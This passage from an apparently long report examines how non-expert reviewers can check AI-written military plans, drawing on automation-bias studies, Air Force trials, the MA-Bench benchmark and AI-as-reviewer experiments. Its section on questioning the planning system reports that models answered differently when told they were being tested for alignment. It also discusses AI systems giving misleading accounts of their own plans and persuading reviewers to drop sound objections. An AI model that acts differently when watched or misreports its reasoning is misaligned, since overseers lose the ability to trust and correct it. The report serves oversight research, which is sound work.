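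In a comment on *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the research, Oliver explains that the roughly 30 percent advantage belonged to the combined forecasts of ordinary volunteers and superforecasters on 139 questions. The researchers did not compare superforecasters directly with analysts, and the data do not allow that comparison.

The groups' forecasts also differed in how they were combined. The analysts traded in a prediction market, where the price of a bet on an event estimates its probability, while the researchers combined the volunteers' estimates with a formula. When the volunteers used a market too, the gap between the groups was small. A market with few traders can also give poor estimates, so much of the 30 percent may come from a better way of combining opinions. The analysts were not necessarily experts on the questions, either, since a specialist in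 one region could be betting on events in another.

The research behind Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is older but more useful for judging what a non-expert has to know. Specialists forecast no better than highly educated people outside their own fields, but undergraduates with only short factual briefings did much worse than either group. This suggests that some general knowledge of politics helps a great deal and that further specialization adds little, at least for political forecasts. One contributor to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* considered the book unsuitable for that review because nobody had yet identified any skilled amateur forecasters.

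Judging how likely a political assumption is to fail is one part of plan review, and it resembles forecasting. A reviewer can turn "the neighbour will open its airspace" into a question with a date and a definite answer, and a good forecaster with no military experience may estimate the probability as well as the planning staff can. Gerber makes a similar recommendation, that planners could use forecasts to notice when a partner's strength or a government's stability is changing, and so when to look at an assumption again.

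However, the tournament's organizers wrote the questions, so forecasting accuracy does not measure the ability to identify which questions matter. A reviewer has to notice that the airspace matters before anyone can estimate whether it will open. Success at predicting elections is also weak evidence that a person can judge how long a brigade needs to cross a river at night.

No published experiment appears to have asked experts and novices to criticize the same military plan. The premortem trials come closest, but they compared techniques, not levels of expertise. A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could plant known faults in a realistic plan, some political and some logistical, and record which ones each group found and how highly the group ranked them.

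### Do people defer to machine advice?

A lay reviewer of an AI-written plan may also trust the plan too much. Researchers call this automation bias, and they call the opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, "algorithm aversion." Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main dangers of military AI come from how people use it, including their tendency to rely on a system even when other evidence contradicts it.

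Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested these reactions on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's by checking the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with only seven or ten seconds for each and with parts of the aircraft hidden.

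In most rounds, participants gave a first answer and then received advice, which they could accept or ignore. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI system or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice. Because participants answered before receiving advice, the researchers could see when it changed their answers.

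Horowitz and Kahn report in their abstract that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to automated advice, and this bias levelled off among people with the strongest backgrounds. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the results.

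A lay reviewer who has used a chatbot for a few months may be in the most vulnerable group. There is less evidence about real experts on AI, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 participants from the original survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, members of the public followed it to a wrong answer 9.0 percent of the time and cadets 3.9 percent. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated that wrong AI advice misled 18.2 percent of the public and 8.3 percent of cadets.

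The public and the cadets rejected correct advice at almost the same rate (45.1 and 44.4 percent), and Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their aversion. But this measure may be flawed. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, a total of 516 for the cadets. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 rounds (236 × 5 × 4/9) should have included AI advice of any kind. The total of 516 is so close to this that it probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer were counted as rejecting correct advice. The result for wrong advice is more reliable, since nobody can switch to the AI's answer unless it differs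 from their own.

The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are almost guessing have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and the gap remained, but five rounds measure skill only roughly.

The comparison cannot show whether military training made the difference, because the cadets had volunteered for an Army career and took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar. They also scored higher on the researchers' index of AI background, but in the adjusted analysis that index did not predict who followed wrong advice. Horowitz (2026), in the Texas National Security Review, suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience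 of AI. The nine-country study gives some support for this, but the West Point study does not show that experience caused the difference between the cadets and the public.

The cadets paid attention to information about the adviser's reliability that the public seems to have ignored. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Telling lay reviewers how well developers have tested an AI planning system may therefore achieve little unless someone also shows them how to use that information.

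A reviewer may have two days to read a plan, while participants had ten seconds to identify an aircraft, and the extra time should help the reviewer resist bad advice. However, participants in the easier rounds could see everything they needed to check the AI's answer, and a lay reviewer looking at a table of fuel requirements often cannot. The experiment also covered only one form of automation bias, following wrong advice. It could not measure how often people fail to act because a system gave no warning, which is the more likely error when a plan leaves something out.

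A reviewer who has read ten sound AI-written plans may read the eleventh less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. As a precaution, reviewers could read the planning packet and write down what they think the plan must assume before opening the plan. This follows the design of the experiment, in which people had to answer before they saw any advice.

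### Which tasks need which knowledge

The five main tasks of a review need different amounts of military knowledge. The table gives a rough division based on the evidence so far, most of which is indirect.

| Task | Knowledge needed | What a lay reviewer can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Finding assumptions | Careful reading for those that leave a trace in the text; knowledge of operations for many of the rest | Most of the first kind, few of the second |
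| Judging importance | An understanding of how the plan's parts depend on one another | A good deal, if the plan explains its reasoning |
| Judging vulnerability | Knowledge of whatever could break the assumption, such as politics, law, weather or equipment | Political and legal assumptions, for a reviewer who knows those subjects |
| Ranking | All of the above, and a sense of which risks professionals normally accept | A provisional order for the staff to correct |
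| Proposing remedies | Operational expertise, since every remedy uses forces, time or supplies | A description of what the remedy has to achieve |

A reviewer can often judge whether an assumption is important without military training. If the host government closes the airport, everyone in the evacuation has to leave by sea, which plainly changes the plan. Judging whether a quantity matters is harder. A two-hour delay may be trivial in one operation but ruin another, for instance because the tide will be too low for the ships to leave.

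To judge whether an assumption could fail, a reviewer needs knowledge of its subject more than a military background. An infantry officer may know as little as a former ambassador about how quickly a port can load a ship. For each assumption, a lay reviewer should therefore ask who would know whether it could fail. If two experts disagree about that, the reviewer has found a real uncertainty without having to decide which of them is right.

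A lay reviewer working alone is likely to do worst at ranking objections. The reviewer can at least separate problems that would stop the operation from those that would only make it slower or more expensive, and state a confidence level for each. An hour with an experienced planner would probably improve the list more than another day of reading. A planner from outside the staff that produced the plan is preferable, because that staff has a reason to rank awkward objections low.

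Even a reviewer with a well-ranked list should usually leave the remedies to the staff. A reviewer who suggests adding three helicopters to shorten the 30-hour evacuation may not know whether the ship has room to land them. The reviewer can instead say that the plan has to move 1,200 people before the airport road closes, even on the hottest day of the month, and ask the staff to show how it will.

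## Tests of plans written by AI systems

How much a lay reviewer can find also depends on the kinds of mistakes AI systems make when they write plans. A careful civilian can often catch errors in the text, but omissions are harder to notice. Tests since 2025 have begun to show which are more common.

### Where staffs use AI to draft plans

Most of the AI military planning that governments have made public is still experimental. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, write that many countries and defence companies are developing systems to draft courses of action, but that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature these systems are. Two of the three work for South Korea's defence ministry and its research agency. Their paper proposes a design that would cover the whole planning phase, from mission analysis to the choice of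 a course of action. It also cites reports that Anthropic's Claude model helps to analyse intelligence and rank possible targets in the Maven Smart System, an American military intelligence platform. Those tasks can shape a plan, but they are different from writing one.

The US Air Force has published some of the most detailed results. Since 2025 it has held two-week trials in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, try out planning tools written by software companies. In January 2026 the trials' director said that none of the six companies' tools in the most recent trial was ready for planning staffs to use. In September, *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the Air Force would need new doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders and operators were comfortable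 with AI agents.

### The Air Force's trials

The July 2025 trial, DASH 2, was about matching weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, said not all of the AI courses of action would have worked.

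The mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor but did not account for cloudy weather. A lay reviewer might never think to ask about the weather, either here or in the case of the helicopters that lift less in the heat.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the trials, told DefenseScoop that the software and people had about the same error rates (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that correcting a single algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Even if 90 percent of those were valid,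 each problem would have about 30 invalid options. Nobody can review 300 options for each problem, so the tools also ranked them. A reviewer therefore needs to check how the tool ranks its options as well as the option it puts first.

DASH 3, in September 2025, asked for complete courses of action, such as a way to protect a disabled ship or to move aircraft whose home base had been damaged. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, gives these results:

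| | Human staff | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Share judged "viable and tactically valid" | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The gap is large, but it is between people's typical performance and that of the best of several tools. Seven teams built software for the trial, and Henley gives no viability rate for the other six teams' tools. If 40 percent of the worst tool's plans were viable, a headquarters choosing a tool without good information could end up with worse plans than its staff would write.

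Ohlund gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately put the human participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered parts when time was short. The developers of the best tool had adjusted every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that their software could read it. Experienced officers working on familiar problems with their own data would probably have done better than 48 percent, and the tool might have done worse with untidy documents.

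Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense explains who judged viability, what test they used, or whether they knew which courses of action came from a machine. "Viable" presumably means that the force could carry out the plan, which is a lower standard than being likely to succeed. A viable course of action can still rest on an assumption that is about to fail. The trial also provides little evidence about whether developers had solved the weather problem from July. Henley reports that the simulation could not fully include weather, so organizers introduced closed airfields and delays by hand.

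About two decades earlier, researchers used a more careful method to test a planning program called CADET. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) reports that nine serving officers graded plans for five brigade attacks. They gave the computer-aided plans, which took about 20 minutes, nearly the same grades as the human plans, which took about 16 person-hours. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016), which appears to describe the same experiment, explains how the researchers hid each plan's origin. They made some human plans look machine-made, and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to some of the computer's. A judge's opinion of computers therefore could not easily affect the grades, but nine judges and five attacks are too few to detect a small difference.

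In 2026 the Air Force began to connect AI tools. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, a trial in May joined one tool that identified what was happening, one that matched forces to it, and one that drafted courses of action. One captain said his team could now complete five or six tasks in the time it once needed for one. The Air Force had not finished analysing the data and gave no viability figures. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the official account of a later trial, gives none either.

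Those figures would be useful because errors can accumulate from one tool to the next. If each of three tools were right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A mistake in the first tool would also be hard to see in the final plan, which might follow logically from a wrong description of the enemy. To catch it, a reviewer would need to see what each tool passed to the next.

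### How MA-Bench works

The Air Force's trials measured whether short tactical plans could work. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) measures what a planning document leaves out, which is closer to what an auditor checks. It gave language models a planning packet and asked each for a mission analysis.

Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises involving real countries. Each is presented in a packet of ten to twelve documents, including the order from higher headquarters, intelligence reports, lists of forces, legal annexes and the commander's first guidance. The packets range from about 36,000 to about 243,000 characters, or very roughly 6,000 to 40,000 words. They are incomplete on purpose, and they contain unconfirmed reports and figures from different headquarters that do not match. A model earns credit for noticing these problems.

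The experts also wrote 1,257 yes-or-no requirements, between 74 and 170 for each crisis. Of these, 1,100 describe something a good brief should contain. The other 157 describe a mistake, such as stating as confirmed fact that an Iranian proxy was responsible when that judgement was made with moderate confidence.

The requirements fall into three groups by where the answer comes from. The illustrative examples below are based on the evacuation plan from earlier sections, and the last column gives the share of requirements in each group that the models met.

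| Source of the answer | Illustration | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in one document | The port has two berths. | 58% |
| Synthesis of several facts | With two berths and six hours to load a ship, at most eight ships can load in a day. | 49% |
| Inference, because no document contains the answer | The commander must choose between the airport and the port two days before the airport closes, and needs a report on the road to the port by then. | 33% |

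Each requirement also has a weight. A critically important one is worth 9 points, an important one 5 and a slightly important one 2. A wrong move costs 5 points, or 9 if it is critical. The score is:

score = (points for requirements met − points for wrong moves made) / (points for all requirements a brief should meet)

Suppose a crisis had only four items: three things the brief should contain, worth 9, 5 and 2 points, and one critical wrong move. A brief could earn at most 16 points.

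- A brief that meets the 9-point and 5-point requirements and avoids the wrong move scores 14/16, or about 0.88.
- A brief that meets all three requirements but makes the wrong move scores (16 − 9)/16, or about 0.44.
- A brief that makes the wrong move and meets no requirement scores −9/16, or about −0.56.

A complete brief can therefore lose more than half its score if it states a guess as a fact. That penalty seems right because every later step depends on the brief.

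Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested twenty models. Each wrote at least three briefs for every crisis. The instructions listed the twelve parts a mission analysis should have and set a limit of 3,000 words. The researchers cut longer briefs off at the limit, and another AI model graded the briefs against the requirements.

### What the models left out

The best of the twenty models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right, a figure that includes credit for every wrong move it avoided. It included 59 percent of the things a brief should contain. The weakest model got 38 percent of the items right. The weighted scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.57.

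All the models in the test did best on facts that a document stated outright and worst on judgements they had to infer. They also did better at describing the present than at preparing for what might come next. Combined results for sixteen of the models show that they met 72 percent of the requirements about limits on the force, but only 42 percent of those about assumptions, 38 percent about decision points, and 31 percent about the information a commander would need. In RAND's terms, the assumptions and signposts in an AI-written plan are likely to need the most work.

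About 60 percent of the failures were omissions. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues classified the failures by searching for keywords in the grader's explanations, which left 28 percent unclassified. Of the classified failures, about 83 percent were omissions and about 2 percent were incorrect or unsupported statements.

Techniques that start outside the document are better suited to finding omissions than word searches and argument mapping, which examine what the text contains. In a premortem, a reviewer might imagine evacuees stranded at a closed airport and then find nothing in the plan about when to switch to the port.

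Reading the planning packet would also help. The published counts imply that a little over a quarter of the missing items were stated outright in a single document. A civilian could find many of these by listing each document's main points and looking for them in the plan, without knowing how to plan an operation. But a packet may contain thousands of facts, most of which a good brief should leave out. Nearly half of the missing items were inferences, so no sentence in the packet states them for a reader to compare with the plan.

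The models also averaged between 3.1 and 5.0 flagged wrong moves per brief, about half of them critical. These were especially common in the list of known facts, where the models made 44 percent of the mistakes that the experts had written items to catch. A typical mistake is presenting an unconfirmed report as certain. Lay reviewers are well placed to catch this, because they can look up each "fact" in the packet and check whether the wording there is "confirmed", "probably" or "according to one report". Many of the unconfirmed statements belong on the list of assumptions.

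Avoiding mistakes and covering the subject were separate skills. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes but ranked fifth overall. A reviewer can place too much trust in a brief that has few errors but is missing half of what it needs.

Many briefs, including 27 of the 30 by Claude Opus 5, ran past the 3,000-word limit and lost their endings, which caused some of the omissions. When the researchers removed the limit, the average model's score rose by about 0.10, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first, with 0.70. Letting models reason more hardly changed their scores. A reviewer who finds a gap should therefore ask for a longer version before concluding that the system could not have filled it. Longer versions take more time to read, though, and GPT-6 Astra's briefs grew to about 7,000 words without the limit.

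An AI-written plan may also end before it is complete. The content filter on Claude Fable 5.1 cut off nine of the model's 50 briefs in mid-sentence, with no refusal message. All nine came from two of the ten crises. A reviewer can easily see a broken sentence in a raw draft, but an officer who tidies the draft before passing it on may remove the sign that whole sections are missing.

### How far to trust the scores

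The largest gap in *MA-Bench* is that no human staff wrote briefs for comparison, because, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain, a planning team needs a week or more to write one. A score of 62 percent is therefore hard to judge, since nobody knows whether an experienced staff would get 50 percent or 90 under the same rules and word limit. Human planners also omit important things, as the American planners did when they failed to list the absence of organized resistance in Iraq as an assumption. The test shows which parts of an AI-written mission analysis are weakest, but not that a staff should write its own.

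Experts also disagreed about whether a brief met a requirement. Four trained planners graded the same 190 items, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each planner marked about two thirds of the items as failed, that kappa would mean any two of them agreed on about 74 percent of items, compared with 56 percent by chance. They split two against two on 26 items. So one expert may pass a plan that another fails, and a lay reviewer who disagrees with a single expert is not necessarily wrong.

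The count of wrong moves is less reliable than the count of omissions. Most of the planners agreed on 42 of the wrong-move items in their sample. The published percentages imply that they found the mistake in about 7 of these, and that the automated grader found it in about 19. Confusing wording may account for some of the difference, because a "pass" on these items meant that the brief had made the mistake. The researchers corrected 13 such items before the main test, but the true average could still be lower than three to five wrong moves per brief.

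A high score may not mean a better mission analysis, either. The planners confirmed that the grader applied the requirements roughly as they would, but nobody asked experts to read whole briefs alongside the packets and say which brief they would rather plan from. The test also covers only one step of the American planning process, so a model that does well could still write a poor course of action. A model that does badly might improve once a staff corrected its list of assumptions.

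Three of the four authors work for the AI company Scale AI and the fourth works for Data Machines, so the test comes from industry rather than a military college or an independent institute. They released the packets, requirements, briefs and individual verdicts, which lets outsiders check their work.

The results will also go out of date quickly. Developers have already released successors to several of the models, and in three of the four families where the researchers compared two models, the stronger one scored higher. The researchers gave each model the whole packet in a single prompt, and a system that drafts a brief, checks it against each document and revises it might omit much less. The order of difficulty, from stated facts to inferences, is more likely to last than the percentages, because it held for every model tested.

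### Questioning the system that wrote the plan

When a staff has written a plan, a reviewer can ask an officer why a sentence is there. If an AI system wrote the plan, the reviewer can ask the system and will nearly always get an answer, but how the reviewer asks may change that answer.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to imagine leading a country that was deciding whether to start a war. Each scenario described the chance of success, support at home, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost as either low or high, which gave 32 combinations. The models rated their willingness to start the war from 0 to 100, ten times for each combination. They then repeated the ratings with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

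That sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3. All 20 models gave lower ratings, by 5 to 27 points. The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models, but when it was included, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12.

Most of the change came from the models giving less weight to the reasons for war, rather than more weight to civilian deaths. After adjusting for the smaller range of the ratings, Chupilkin found that the chance of success and support at home had much less influence than before. The influence of civilian deaths hardly changed on average, and the influence of military deaths and economic cost fell.

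Chupilkin says this does not establish deception. A model could reasonably have read the extra sentence as an instruction to put human values first, much as a person might answer differently after hearing that a question was about ethics. The sentence was also unusually blunt, and the models gave a single number for an imaginary war and had no packet, forces or map to work from. The experiment did not test how models explain a plan they have already written.

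A reviewer has reason to be careful with an AI system's explanation of its own plan. Suppose a staff asks a system for the fastest way to evacuate a capital, and the plan sends a convoy through a crowded market. A civilian then announces an ethical audit and asks how the system weighed the danger to bystanders. In response to the audit, the system may describe that danger as a major concern even if it had no effect on the route. The civilian would still not know why the plan uses that road.

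As one precaution, the reviewer can ask the question as a staff officer would, then as an auditor in a separate session, and compare the answers. A better precaution, suggested by Chupilkin's method, is to change a fact and see whether the plan changes. The reviewer can have the system write the plan several times from the original packet and several times from a copy in which the market is empty. If the convoy takes the same road just as often in both sets of plans, the crowd probably did not influence the choice. This test needs very little military knowledge, but it does need access to the system and some patience, because the same packet can produce different plans on different attempts.

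The reviewer may also change their mind for bad reasons. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Those results concern opinions and donations, and a planning tool may not have been told to win an argument. But a system that can out-argue a champion debater can probably defend a weak plan convincingly, especially to a reader who knows little about the subject.

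Unlike the adviser in the aircraft experiments, a planning system can give reasons, and it can keep giving new ones until the objection seems foolish. Suppose the reviewer asks whether five helicopters can move 1,200 people in 20 hours. The system might correctly describe crew rotation, refuelling and landing procedures but leave out that the helicopters carry fewer passengers in the heat. A civilian reviewer might then drop the best objection on the list because the answer sounded expert.

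Reviewers can protect themselves by writing down their objections before they question the system and keeping the original wording whatever it replies. They should ask for the document and passage that support each answer, and read the passage. They should not close an objection that depends on what forces can do on the system's reply alone. If the plan relies on helicopters, for example, they should ask a pilot or the officer responsible for them how many passengers each one can carry on the hottest day of the month.

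## Using AI systems as reviewers

A lay reviewer may have no pilot to ask about helicopters. The obvious substitute is a second AI system, separate from the one that wrote the plan. The reviewer could use it in four main ways:

| What the AI system does | Example from the evacuation plan | What the lay reviewer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the plan's assumptions | Each helicopter can carry 24 people | Decide which ones matter and who can check them |
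| Argues against the plan | In the heat, the airlift will take 30 hours instead of 20 | Judge whether the argument is sound |
| Grades the plan against an expert checklist | Does the plan give the helicopters' capacity at the forecast temperature? | Obtain a suitable checklist and check the grades |
| Debates another AI system | One argues that the airlift can finish in time, the other that it cannot | Decide which side is right |

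When an AI system grades against a checklist, the operational knowledge comes mostly from the people who wrote the list. In the other three arrangements, the AI system has to supply that knowledge itself.

### How good AI criticism is

The best evidence on whether AI systems can criticize expert work comes from science, not military planning. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a measure combining these judgments, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent, compared with 48.2 percent for each paper's best-rated human reviewer. About a quarter of the issues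 that the AI reviewers raised had not been raised by any human reviewer.

The comparison somewhat favors the AI systems because they could submit at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers averaged nearly nine, and a reviewer who submits only a few criticisms can leave out the weak ones. Most of the AI systems' incorrect criticisms arose because they knew too little about the methods of specialized fields, lost track of details across long papers and supplementary files, or treated minor issues as serious. All three weaknesses would cause trouble with a military plan, which has long annexes and depends on specialized knowledge. Treating minor issues as serious would also make it even harder for a lay reviewer to rank objections.

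The scientists could recognize a bad criticism because they worked in the papers' fields, but a lay reviewer often can't. AI systems are also weak at listing assumptions themselves. In MA-Bench, they left out many assumptions and made 29 percent of the assumption-related mistakes that the experts had listed in advance.

A detailed AI critique may also narrow what people look for. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to prove anything, but writing down one's own objections before reading the critique is an easy precaution here too.

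### Grading against an expert checklist

MA-Bench used an AI system, GPT-5.6, to grade the mission analyses that other models wrote. To test this grader, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of four trained planners on the 164 items where the planners had a majority view. The grader agreed with the majority on 78 percent of them, compared with about 52 percent expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

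This is close to how well planners agree with one another. The average kappa between each planner and the majority of the other three was 0.52, and the grader's was 0.46. However, the researchers chose the grader's instructions partly because those instructions gave the best agreement on this sample, so the grader might do slightly worse on new plans. Two other models given the same instructions agreed less with the planners, with a kappa of 0.43 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and only 0.34 for Claude Opus 5.

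The grader did worst on the most harmful errors, where its agreement with the planners fell to 64 percent and kappa to 0.21. The published percentages show that, of only 22 such items, the planners found the error in two, and the grader found it in the same two and eight others. All the disagreements were therefore false alarms, perhaps partly because of the items' confusing wording. Such false alarms would waste a staff's time. The sample had only two real errors, too few to tell how often the grader would miss one.

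The grader worked from a checklist, without the planning packet. For each question, experts had written the correct answer and what counted as a pass or a failure. If the correct answer was that eight ships could load in a day, the grader only had to check whether the brief included that figure, which required no knowledge of ports. The result shows that an AI system can apply experts' knowledge about as consistently as a planner can, but not that it has that knowledge itself. If the experts had forgotten to ask about the heat, the grader would have passed a plan that ignored it.

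### How steady an AI grader's rulings are

Wargames have a similar grading problem, because an umpire has to decide whether a move succeeds when no correct answer exists. Some umpires follow fixed rules, some use their own judgement, and others start from the rules and adjust the result. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested how much this choice affects AI umpires, using 378 moves from nine scripted games about a security incident at an AI company.

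For each move, a player stated the odds of success, the umpire set a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the original die rolls and changed only the umpire. In one case a player claimed a 60 percent chance and the die showed 10. The move succeeded under the rulebook but failed when Gemini 3.1 Pro set a higher target. The next table shows how often outcomes changed when Epstein ran the same umpire again or replaced it with another company's model.

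| Change | Umpire adjusts the rulebook's target | Umpire sets the target alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 run again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro run again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| One model replaced by the other | 7.7% | 17.5% |

An AI umpire with no fixed starting point contradicted itself on about one move in seven. A lay reviewer who asks an AI system "Is this plan sound?" also gives it no fixed starting point. A checklist should make the system's grades more consistent, although Epstein did not test one on plans.

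Total scores can hide these changes. A panel of four models from different developers reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful moves rose only from 271 to 279 because most of the reversals cancelled each other out. A reviewer should therefore compare individual findings from two runs, not just the overall grades, and treat any finding that changes as unsettled.

Neither the panel's disagreements nor its stated confidence helped identify doubtful rulings. The panel was no more likely to depart from the rulebook on moves where its members disagreed widely than on other moves. Members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. A lay reviewer who plans to consult an expert only when the AI system reports uncertainty may therefore never consult one.

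Epstein measured consistency, not accuracy, and had no human umpires for comparison. Experienced officers might contradict themselves just as often.

### AI devil's advocates in groups

Using an AI system as devil's advocate spares people the career risk of that role, but nobody will mistake its objections for sincere dissent, which worked better than role-play in experiments with people. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial with modest results. The researchers asked 120 small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, and gave each group advice from a prediction program they had deliberately trained on biased data. In most groups, GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, challenged either the program's advice or the group's majority view.

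Only one of the four versions improved accuracy significantly (*p* = .047). In that version, GPT-3.5 challenged the program and took part throughout the discussion instead of only asking questions at the start. A plan's reviewers would most want groups to follow the program's wrong advice less often, but even this version did not reduce that significantly. Members of these groups made the most accurate decisions but rated their own performance lowest. Whether a staff enjoys having an AI critic may therefore be a poor guide to whether the critic helps.

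Rank can limit the effect of an AI critic. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors were given reasons to prefer one option and the juniors another. Juniors were more satisfied with the outcome when an AI system posted counterarguments. But across the whole experiment, the final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time.

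In another version, the junior could privately send an objection to the AI system, which reworded it and posted it as its own. This was supposed to protect juniors, but it made them feel less safe, and they rated their psychological safety at 3.17 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.25 without AI. Some seniors said they gave the messages less attention because an AI system had posted them. The tasks had no correct answer, so we can't tell whether the seniors were wrong to do so. Even so, people in a headquarters will probably take an AI system's objection more seriously if a person has checked it and is willing to defend it.

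The most encouraging group experiment used a hidden profile, a design in which key information is split among the group's members. None of the premortem trials used this design. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 three-person groups choose among three job candidates. In two thirds of the groups, an AI system used either the group chat or private messages to summarize the discussion, prompt quiet members, and argue for an alternative when everyone seemed to be agreeing too quickly.

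All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5 percent of the groups with AI help and 32.6 percent of those without it. The public and private versions did equally well. Because the AI system did all three jobs, the contribution of devil's advocacy alone is unknown. The groups were also made up of strangers who communicated by typing, without a senior officer in charge.

The AI system did not know the candidates' ratings or which candidate was best, so it helped by getting people to use what they already knew. A lay reviewer could use an AI system the same way at a meeting with the staff. The system would not need to know how long a port takes to unload a ship if it could get the one officer who knows this to speak up.

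### Debate before a lay judge

Researchers studying how people could supervise more capable AI systems have compared debate with "consultancy". In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers before a judge. In a consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer and the judge questions it, much as a reviewer might question the system that wrote a plan. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate, and many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

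*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with 507 people who were not experts on the questions. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. They then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general subject.

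Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate, and fell slightly, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, among those who questioned a consultant. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, each group had fewer than a hundred people, and the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The debate group's final score was also not much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

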